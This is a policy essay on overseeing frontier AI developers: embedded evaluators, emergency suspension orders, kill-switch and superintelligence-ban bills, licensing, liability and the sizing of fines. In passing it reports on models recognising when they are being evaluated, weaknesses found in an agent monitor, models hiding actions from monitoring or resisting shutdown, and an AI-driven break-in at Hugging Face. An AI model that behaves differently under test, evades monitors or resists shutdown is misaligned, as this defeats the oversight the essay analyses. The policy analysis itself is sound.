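In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies said that evaluators should control what they publish. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

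Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in a few defined categories but can't veto a report, and METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

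Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. The biosecurity group SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to this kind of commercial tie. An evaluator that hopes to sell a company other services has much the same problem as Gujarat's auditors.

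METR accepts computing credits from AI companies but no payment for its evaluations. Because donors fund it, it does not depend on fees, but companies could still withdraw its access. Concern about losing access has already affected the wording of its Hugging Face report.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for dangerous behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

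These projects are useful, but they give assessors much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

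Those restrictions could hide the kind of failure that preceded the Hugging Face attack, when warnings inside OpenAI didn't reach the people in charge. An assessor who studies only models and training records might never learn about an ignored warning that staff messages might quickly reveal.

Evaluators can learn a lot even from limited access. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of OpenAI's new assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Illinois will require that check in 2028, unless Congress overrides its law first.

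## Licences, emergency orders and bans

An auditor who finds a dangerous model can report it, but someone else needs the power to stop the company from using it. No American law on frontier AI gives officials that power yet. Proposals range from temporary orders against a single model, through licences for every developer, to a permanent ban on much of what AGI developers hope to build.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

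The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House text of the bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so the Secretary wouldn't have to wait for the harm to happen. The Secretary could act with or without a referral from an independent verification organisation.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, it takes effect at once. At this stage, the Secretary needs only a preliminary judgement that the danger exists. The Secretary would normally have to warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning by explaining in writing why there was no time for one.

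The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule by 10 April. The Secretary may choose an officer to preside. The company can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it.

The provisional order expires after 45 days, on 15 April, or seven days after the ruling if that is sooner. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that the risk exists and the facts that support it. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

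Until the final order is issued, judges can hear only a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Afterwards, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The judge considers whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether the decision was the best one.

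An order could be much narrower than a shutdown. For example, the Secretary might forbid a company to test a model's hacking skills on any internet-connected network while letting customers keep their access. The order would have to state what the company must do to get it lifted. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output, so the company couldn't avoid it by retraining the model under another name.

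The bill doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be. Its list of dangerous conduct covers an attack like the Hugging Face one, but the Secretary would also have needed to find that further use of the model created a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which is arguable. The power to stop a model is also much less useful if officials learn about the danger after the company has dealt with it. By the time the government knew about OpenAI's role in the attack, the company was already locking the model away. An order would have done more good in late May or June, when OpenAI's staff saw the first warnings and nobody outside the company knew of them.

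### Stopping a model in Europe, and the kill switch proposal

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can act against any company that offers such a model in the EU, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

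Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This process is better suited to a slow disagreement about whether safeguards are good enough than to an escaped agent. The Commission's power over the European market also wouldn't stop a company in San Francisco from running the model in its own offices.

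An order to shut down a model achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would therefore require companies to maintain the ability to stop a system from running, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the system down or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps matter if a hospital or a power company has come to depend on the model.

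A press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the department could give an order only after deciding that a listed incident "has occurred". But some listed incidents fall well short of a catastrophe. They include unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring or interfering with a lawful shutdown, even if nobody is hurt.

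The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If it didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court without waiting for a final order, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires that wait.

| | What allows officials to act | Models used only inside the company | How long the restriction lasts |
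|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | Probably not covered | No fixed limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A listed incident that has already happened | Not covered | No fixed limit |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An imminent catastrophic risk | Covered | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |

None of these powers works well on a model whose weights are public. A company can shut down its own servers, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded.

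### What a suspension would cost

Suppose a developer earns $1.2 billion a month from one model, or about $40 million a day. A provisional order that took the model off the market for the full 45 days would cost the developer $1.8 billion in revenue. If a 90-day final order followed, the total would reach $5.4 billion. A $50 million fine would equal 30 hours of revenue from the model.

The loss in profit would be smaller, since the developer would save on computing and could offer customers an older model. The loss could also last longer than the order. If a tenth of the revenue moved permanently to a rival, the developer would keep losing $120 million a month after the suspension ended.

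These sums also show that fines alone can't enforce a shutdown. Defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, which may be less than the model earns. A court injunction and the threat of prison would therefore matter more to this developer.

The cost of a suspension depends on how much the model earns, not on how careless the company was, and customers who did nothing wrong lose a service they rely on. Officials may therefore hesitate to use it for anything but the worst failures. A laboratory that sells nothing would lose time rather than revenue, although a company racing to build AGI might mind that just as much.

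### Asking permission first

Under an emergency order, the government has to show that a model is dangerous. A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to satisfy a regulator before it goes ahead. The regulator can later suspend or revoke the licence, as California did with the driverless-car company Cruise in 2023.

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) set out the case for considering licences in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They identified three features of frontier models that make ordinary product regulation hard:

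- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools.
- Nobody knows how to make a model reliably refuse every harmful request, so a developer can't simply promise that its product will behave.
- Abilities spread quickly once someone publishes or steals the weights, and a recall is then impossible.

All three make it risky to wait for harm and then punish it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, including a risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring. They discussed enforcing these standards through options such as licensing and a regulator that could penalise breaches. They also warned that a badly designed system could slow innovation and favour established companies.

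A legislature would have to decide when a developer needs permission. It could require a licence to train a very large model, to use one internally, or to release one. It would also have to decide what happens when the regulator doesn't answer an application. Under America's 1938 drug law, a company could go ahead if the FDA didn't answer, but since 1962 it has had to wait for approval. An understaffed AI regulator would let models through under the first rule and delay them under the second.

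Neither American nor European law requires developers to get permission before they release a frontier model. China's 2023 rules come closer. They make many companies complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public, though their main purpose is to control content.

### What a regulator would have to measure

A regulator would need to know what the model can do, including whether it can break into well-defended computers or help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It would also need to know whether the safeguards hold when skilled people try to get around them, and how well the company protects the model's weights. For agents, it would need evidence of how the model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being monitored.

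Tests can reveal a danger much more easily than they can rule one out. Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is no higher than roughly one in 1,000. A model that handled a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

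Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The models did much better than chance, although not as well as people. A model that can recognise a test might behave well during licensing tests but not after it is licensed.

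Regulators approve drugs and aircraft without proof that they are safe, and a regulator doesn't need perfect tests to reject a model that fails them. A licence could also impose conditions that don't depend on predicting a model's behaviour, such as keeping agents off the open internet during hacking tests. I think this is the best case for licensing at present. But a licence would be a mistake if officials or customers took it as a certificate that the model was safe.

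### How long approval might take

A drug company can sell the same medicine for decades, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. A 60-day review of each model would have taken about as long as the gap between them. If a new model could help doctors or find security flaws before criminals did, people would go without those benefits during the review.

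Officials also have a reason to be too slow, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but few people notice when a useful one arrives late. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the tougher American drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The law may not have caused the whole drop, because new drugs also became rarer in Britain, but his study is still a serious reason for caution about positive approval.

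House Speaker Mike Johnson made a broader version of this objection in September, when he said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and warned that the US could lose the race to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). The comparison with China is weaker for licences, since Chinese companies already have to register before a public launch. A licensing system could also reduce delay by reviewing models while companies run their own tests, setting a deadline for decisions, and exempting small updates. These measures would help only if the regulator had staff who understood the models.

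### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that is better than people at most kinds of thinking. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written rules and set up a way to review models. After the pause, other advanced models would probably need something close to a licence.

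Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI argue that companies can't be trusted to stop by themselves. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders' office pointed out that major developers had said they would pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. A company that broke the ban could be forcibly dissolved, losing all permission to operate.

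A ban avoids the question of how safe a model must be, but officials still have to decide which models it covers. Sanders and Casar have changed how they describe the systems their bill would ban. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would ban AGI as most people define it. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Under this wording, a system that only matched human performance could be legal.

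The bill could make that difference irrelevant, because it also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Crowell & Moring list two others, the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down.

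The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the bill would make it illegal to develop or even possess models that companies already use. A ban aimed at future AI could then shut down much of the current industry. Some supporters may want that, but others may think they are voting for something much narrower. The bill's vagueness also matters to individual engineers because, as Reason notes, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

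Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who supports the Sanders–Casar bill, plans to introduce his own. It would ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, at least until the government has created adequate guardrails, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Khanna doesn't think such AI exists, calling it "something we don't have the capability to do right now", as quoted in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*.

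Khanna describes a ban on future technology, but the precursor clause in the bill he supports seems to cover current technology. His own definition could easily cover too little. A company could let a model design its successor, write the code and run the experiments, then have an employee approve the result after a quick look. It could then argue that this approval counts as human input and that the ban doesn't apply.

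The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed by Representative George Whitesides, another California Democrat, might help define which work to ban. According to his office, the Act would let federal evaluators ask developers to estimate how much AI development work happens without human review. Evaluators would also test directly whether a model can do AI research by itself. With several years of such figures, Congress could ban work above a stated level of automation rather than relying on words like "greatly". However, automation might reach a dangerous level before Congress has those figures.

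A broad ban has little chance while Trump can veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Casar is now also discussing a "skinny bill" limited to self-improving AI, which he thinks might attract Republicans. Because that bill would have fewer provisions, how it defined the AI it covered would matter even more.

### Who should be able to switch a model off?

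The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the fear that a president could use a shutdown power against disfavoured companies. In November 2026 it proposed that officials should have to persuade a judge before any shutdown, with the burden of proof on the government and a clear threshold for action.

As evidence, Cato cites the White House's use of its framework for evaluating models and its recent treatment of Anthropic. Cato doesn't explain what happened in either case, so the examples add little to the argument. The framework may be the voluntary process, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that Trump created in June for companies to share models with the government before release. Even a voluntary review can give officials influence over a company that wants to stay on good terms with them.

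The FRONTIER Act meets some of Cato's conditions. It names the official responsible, puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing, and uses the same casualty and damage figures that Cato quotes with approval from Anthropic's draft law. Those figures set the size of the catastrophe but not its probability, so a hostile Secretary could describe a very unlikely disaster as "impending".

The bill's greater weakness is that a company could go 45 days without an ordinary court review. In the example above, that delay would cost the company $1.8 billion even if it eventually won. The bill would also require the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress would get a copy within three days, but the public might never learn that an official had threatened a company and then withdrawn the order in exchange for a concession.

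Cato's own solution could be too slow if AI agents were already attacking other computers. Congress could adapt a compromise from American surveillance law, which lets the attorney general authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately in an emergency but requires an application to a court within seven days. The Secretary could likewise stop a model for up to a week in an emergency, but would need a judge's approval for anything longer. The government could still act within hours, and a company it disfavoured would get an independent hearing before the order did most of its damage.

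### Models that never leave the company

If the law requires permission only for release, a developer can use its most capable model internally without approval. It might have the model write code, run experiments and train the next model. The rule could encourage this, since internal use would become the quickest way to benefit from a new system. The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a requirement to get a licence before release would have applied too late.

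The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the Sanders–Casar ban would both cover internal use. A licensing law could do the same by requiring approval before a company trains a model above a certain size or gives it access to its own research systems. Rules on internal use would be harder to enforce than rules on public releases. Officials can see a large data centre, but they can't tell from outside whether its computers are serving customers or letting a model run experiments on its successor. Khanna's plan would give officials a way to find out by putting independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and having them report directly to a new federal agency.

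## How a penalty is meant to change a company's decision

Even with auditors inside every laboratory, a developer might break a safety rule because it expects to gain more than it will lose in punishment. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He meant this to cover white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery. The assumption probably fits companies better than it fits most robbers, since companies already make decisions by estimating costs and returns.

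### The gain, the fine and the chance of punishment

Suppose a company would gain an amount G from a breach, and officials have a chance p of catching and punishing it. If the fine is F, the company would pay p × F on average. The breach is profitable when G is larger than p × F, so the fine has to exceed G/p to deter it.

Suppose a developer can gain $500 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model a month early. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion to make this unprofitable on average. With a $1 billion fine, the company would pay only $200 million on average and come out $300 million ahead.

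| Chance of punishment | Fine that cancels a $500 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion |
| 20% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 80% | $625 million |

F includes everything the company loses when officials catch it. If the company lost $1 billion in profit because customers left over the breach, a fine of just over $1.5 billion would be enough. Making the company hand back its gain also counts towards F, but deters little by itself. With a 20% chance of having to return the $500 million, the company would still expect to keep $400 million.

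Mistakes by officials weaken deterrence, because deterrence depends on how much a breach raises the chance of punishment. If officials wrongly punished 5% of the companies that had run the test, breaking the rule would add only 15 percentage points to a company's risk of punishment, and the fine would have to exceed about $3.3 billion. Vague rules make such mistakes more likely.

Catching offenders takes investigators and courts, while a larger fine costs the public almost nothing. Becker pointed out that if offenders cared only about the average penalty, a government could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. With a 1% chance of punishment, our developer would face a fine of more than $50 billion for one skipped test. Becker recognised that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so harsh, which would lower the chance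 of punishment further.

Some people also care about risk, not just the average penalty. Becker showed that someone who dislikes risk responds more to a 10% increase in the fine than to a 10% increase in the chance of conviction, while the reverse is true of someone who likes risk. The research he cited on American felonies usually found a stronger response to the chance of conviction. It isn't obvious which group AGI developers belong to, though people who stake billions of dollars on an unproven technology may not be especially cautious.

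### Paying for the harm

Under liability, the company pays for the damage its model does, so its decision depends on how much a precaution would reduce that bill.

Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 10% to 2%. The expected loss falls from $1 billion to $200 million, a saving of $800 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the company would have to pay for only half of such accidents, perhaps because victims often can't prove who caused them, it saves only $400 million and skips the safeguard. Doubling the damages to $20 billion would bring its expected saving back to $800 million, even though it would still pay only half the time.

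*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the general rule that if a company pays for harm it causes with probability q, damages should equal the harm divided by q. The company's expected costs then match society's, so its cheapest choice is also the best one overall.

Damages above that level can cause waste. Suppose a further safeguard costs $300 million and removes the remaining 2% risk, which prevents $200 million in expected harm. With damages of $20 billion, the company would sensibly leave it out. If courts awarded $40 billion, the company would buy it to avoid an expected bill of $400 million. If the possibility of deaths justifies the extra safeguard, the harm should be counted as more than $10 billion.

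Two main rules decide when a company has to pay. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, which Shavell describes as the dominant rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. The court also has to decide how much care was enough, which even specialist auditors struggle to do for frontier models. If courts often get this wrong, companies may buy safeguards that do little good, just to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

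Negligence also does little to limit how often a careful company takes a risk. Suppose our developer has installed the $500 million safeguard, and a court would accept this as reasonable care. Releasing one more model would earn $150 million, but the remaining 2% chance of a $10 billion accident means an expected loss of $200 million to other people. The developer pays none of that loss under negligence, so it releases the model, whereas under strict liability it would expect to lose $50 million and wouldn't release it. Shavell gives research and development as an example of what courts would find hard to include in a standard of care, so this weakness could matter a good deal for AI.

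### Liability or regulation?

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell found that four factors determine whether liability controls a risk better than advance rules do: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. As Shavell explains in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a regulator who can't tell dangerous companies from safer ones has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

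For example, suppose two developers look alike to the regulator, but an accident would cost $2 billion at one and $18 billion at the other. The $500 million safeguard would prevent $160 million in expected harm at the safer company and $1.44 billion at the more dangerous one. Requiring both to buy it would cost $1 billion and prevent $1.6 billion in expected harm, a net gain of $600 million. If the companies always had to pay for accidents, only the more dangerous one would buy the safeguard, and the net gain would rise to $940 million. But if that company expected to pay less than about 35% of the time, neither would buy the safeguard and there would be no gain. Requiring the safeguard would then be much better, even though the safer company would spend $500 million to prevent $160 million in expected harm.

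Officials can also know things that companies don't. Shavell added this possibility to his model and found that a rule could correct companies that underestimated a danger. Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. An agency that received confidential reports from every developer might have noticed the pattern sooner and told all of them to check.

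A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, so the developer responsible might be unable to pay for the damage. This is a reason to favour regulation, because a rule that requires a test before release applies to a company however little money it has.

Regulation also has an advantage over lawsuits when harm is hidden or scattered, because the victims are less likely to sue. Hugging Face could have sued over the attack on its servers, but the Australian authorities couldn't have sued over the Medicare breach until OpenAI told them about it. If a terrorist used an AI model to help design a virus, the people who fell ill might never find out which company had trained the model.

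The running costs of liability and regulation are harder to compare. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar victims receive, the liability system costs a dollar or more, mostly in legal expenses and the parties' time. But those costs arise only after harm, whereas regulators must also pay to inspect careful companies. Regulation looks relatively cheap for frontier AI because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and inspecting them every year is much easier than inspecting millions of drivers.

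The case for advance rules is strongest for catastrophes, when victims may be unable to sue and the company couldn't pay them anyway. Liability is more useful for smaller accidents with identifiable victims, such as break-ins at other companies.

Shavell concluded that it is usually best to use both liability and safety regulation. If companies expect to pay for much of the harm they cause, officials can set a moderate minimum standard, because the most dangerous companies will go beyond it to avoid damages. But if companies expect to pay very little, the standard has to be as strict as it would be without liability. A legislature that relaxes its safety rules because victims can sue should therefore check that victims could actually win damages.

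### Punishing the breach or the accident

Two developers that skip the safeguard might each have a 10% chance of a $10 billion accident. If only one has the accident and penalties depend on harm, that company pays billions and the other pays nothing, although they made the same decision. If penalties depend on the breach, both pay the same fine, provided officials catch both.

In Becker's model, this kind of luck doesn't weaken deterrence, because both companies faced the same expected penalty when they made their choice. But managers also learn from experience. If the 10% risk recurs every year, a careless company has a 59% chance of going five years without an accident. By then its managers may believe the safeguard was never necessary, and they may have promoted the people who argued against it.

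A careful developer that buys the safeguard still has a 2% chance of an accident. It makes sense to have the developer compensate the victims, but an investigator would need more evidence than the accident itself to conclude that the developer had been careless.

The main practical advantage of punishing breaches rather than accidents is that the penalties can be much smaller, so a developer is more likely to be able to pay them. If an auditor would notice and report a missing safeguard 80% of the time, a fine of just over $625 million would remove the gain from leaving it out. If the company instead paid only for accidents, and for only half of them, damages would have to exceed $12.5 billion to make the safeguard worth buying.

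But once a company has installed the required safeguard, the fine gives it no reason to look for something better. Liability rewards any precaution that prevents harm, including one no official has thought of.

A legislature could also penalise near misses. If an AI agent enters a stranger's computer but does no damage, its developer has clearly failed to control it, even if the company followed every written procedure. Near misses are much more common than catastrophes, so companies would get more frequent warnings that their precautions were inadequate. But penalties would also give companies a reason to keep quiet about near misses.

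### When the greater loss is coming second

The $500 million gain in the first example came from an extra month of sales. In a race to build AGI, releasing a month earlier might also help a developer dominate the market. If it raised the developer's chance of winning a $20 billion business by 15 percentage points, the expected gain would rise by $3 billion to $3.5 billion. With the same 20% chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed $17.5 billion to make early release unprofitable.

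Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The most able team usually wins when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more able one by lowering its safety level.

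Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

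| Number of teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster when μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's ability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own ability or both teams' abilities. A team that finds out it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader with a rival close behind risks losing if it is very careful. The result concerns ability, so it doesn't count against publishing safety plans. But officials might want to keep secret any reports that reveal how close each company is to a breakthrough.

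The teams in this model take these risks even though a disaster is the worst outcome for them too. A fine for causing a disaster won't make a developer much more careful if it already expects to lose everything in one. A penalty for falling below a common safety level could work better, because a team that obeyed the rule would have less reason to fear that a rival was neglecting safety. But the penalty only helps if the rule binds everyone in the race. An American developer that worried mainly about a Chinese rival that the rule didn't cover might still prefer to risk the fine.

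These percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed one race with one winner. Real developers release new models every few months and often catch up with each other. If a developer loses little by coming second in one round, ordinary fines are more likely to work.

### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can also make people more willing to break a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found this at ten private nurseries in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after the four o'clock closing time and a teacher had to stay behind. The contract with parents gave the closing time but didn't mention a penalty for lateness.

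The researchers counted late pick-ups for four weeks. They then had six randomly chosen nurseries introduce a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four nurseries changed nothing. After twelve weeks, the six nurseries dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

| Average late pick-ups per nursery each week | Before the fine | With the fine | After the fine ended |
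|---|---|---|---|
| Six nurseries with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four nurseries without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the nurseries with the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations but couldn't tell which was right. Parents may have worried at first that being late too often would have a serious consequence, such as losing their child's place, and then concluded from the fine that the worst they were likely to face was a small payment. Or they may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine made her extra time feel like a service they could buy.

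The researchers accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied a French town that had more success with a better-designed fine. Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013, and the average number of late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Officials had also consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment in Haifa, and it can't show which feature reduced lateness.

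A fine may remove less guilt at a large company than it did among the parents in Haifa, because the company's lawyers probably calculate the likely penalty before any fine exists. But its engineers may refuse to skip a test because they think it would be wrong, and a manager could more easily overrule them if the law set a modest fine for skipping it. If the maximum fine is fixed, executives also know the most they can lose in fines, as the parents did. Larger fines for repeat offences and the possibility of a suspension would make it harder for a company to treat breaches as a routine expense.

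### Punishing managers as well as the company

Large cases can take years to investigate and appeal. If a company discounts future money by 10% a year, a $2.5 billion fine that it pays in five years is worth about $1.55 billion today. With a 20% chance of punishment, the expected cost is $310 million, so a breach that gains $500 million is still profitable. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed about $4 billion. A law could offset the delay by charging interest from the date of the breach.

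Becker's calculation works for a company only if the people who run it care about its future losses. The manager who chooses the release date may collect a bonus this year, while the shareholders pay the fine in five years. Adding interest to the fine wouldn't deter a manager who expects to leave before it is due.

If a large fine would hurt shareholders, and they can see what managers are doing, they can tie managers' pay and promotion to following the rules. Fining managers personally would then add little, especially if the company reimbursed them or raised their salaries to cover the risk.

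Personal penalties add more when the company can't or won't discipline the people in charge. A founder who controls the board may have nobody above him. Shareholders also have less reason to restrain him if the company couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Shavell lists criminal liability among the possible responses to that problem.

The manager's gain is also much smaller than the company's, so a penalty can be large for her without being large for the company. Suppose she gets a $4 million bonus for releasing the model on time, and has a 20% chance of being punished if she skips the test to meet the deadline. Taking back the bonus wouldn't be enough, since she would still keep $3.2 million on average. A personal fine would have to exceed $20 million, which may be more than she owns. When a fine can't deter her, a ban from running an AI company could, as could a prison sentence,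 which her employer can't serve for her.

Penalties on individual managers can also make them too cautious. A manager who could go to prison over a release, but gains little if the model helps doctors find new treatments, may delay the release for checks that barely improve safety. Legislators can reduce this danger by keeping the harshest penalties for deliberate or reckless breaches of clear rules.

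A personal penalty also has to fall on someone with the power to prevent the breach. Punishing an engineer whose warnings were ignored would do no good. But if the law punishes executives only for what they knew, they may avoid learning about problems. A better rule would make a named executive responsible for getting engineers' warnings to the people who can stop a test, and require that executive to certify before each release that the company has run the tests it promised.

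## Fines and criminal penalties in current law, and their size

The frontier AI laws of California and New York fine only the company, so an executive who lets a developer skip a promised safety test faces little personal risk under them. The fines are also tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Bills in Congress and in New York would add daily fines and, for a few offences, prison.

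### A fixed sum for each violation

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. A large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own safety framework, or making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million for the most serious violations.

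New York also reduced its proposed penalties. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version that takes effect in January 2027 allows up to $1 million and $3 million. These penalties are again for breaches and false statements rather than for harm.

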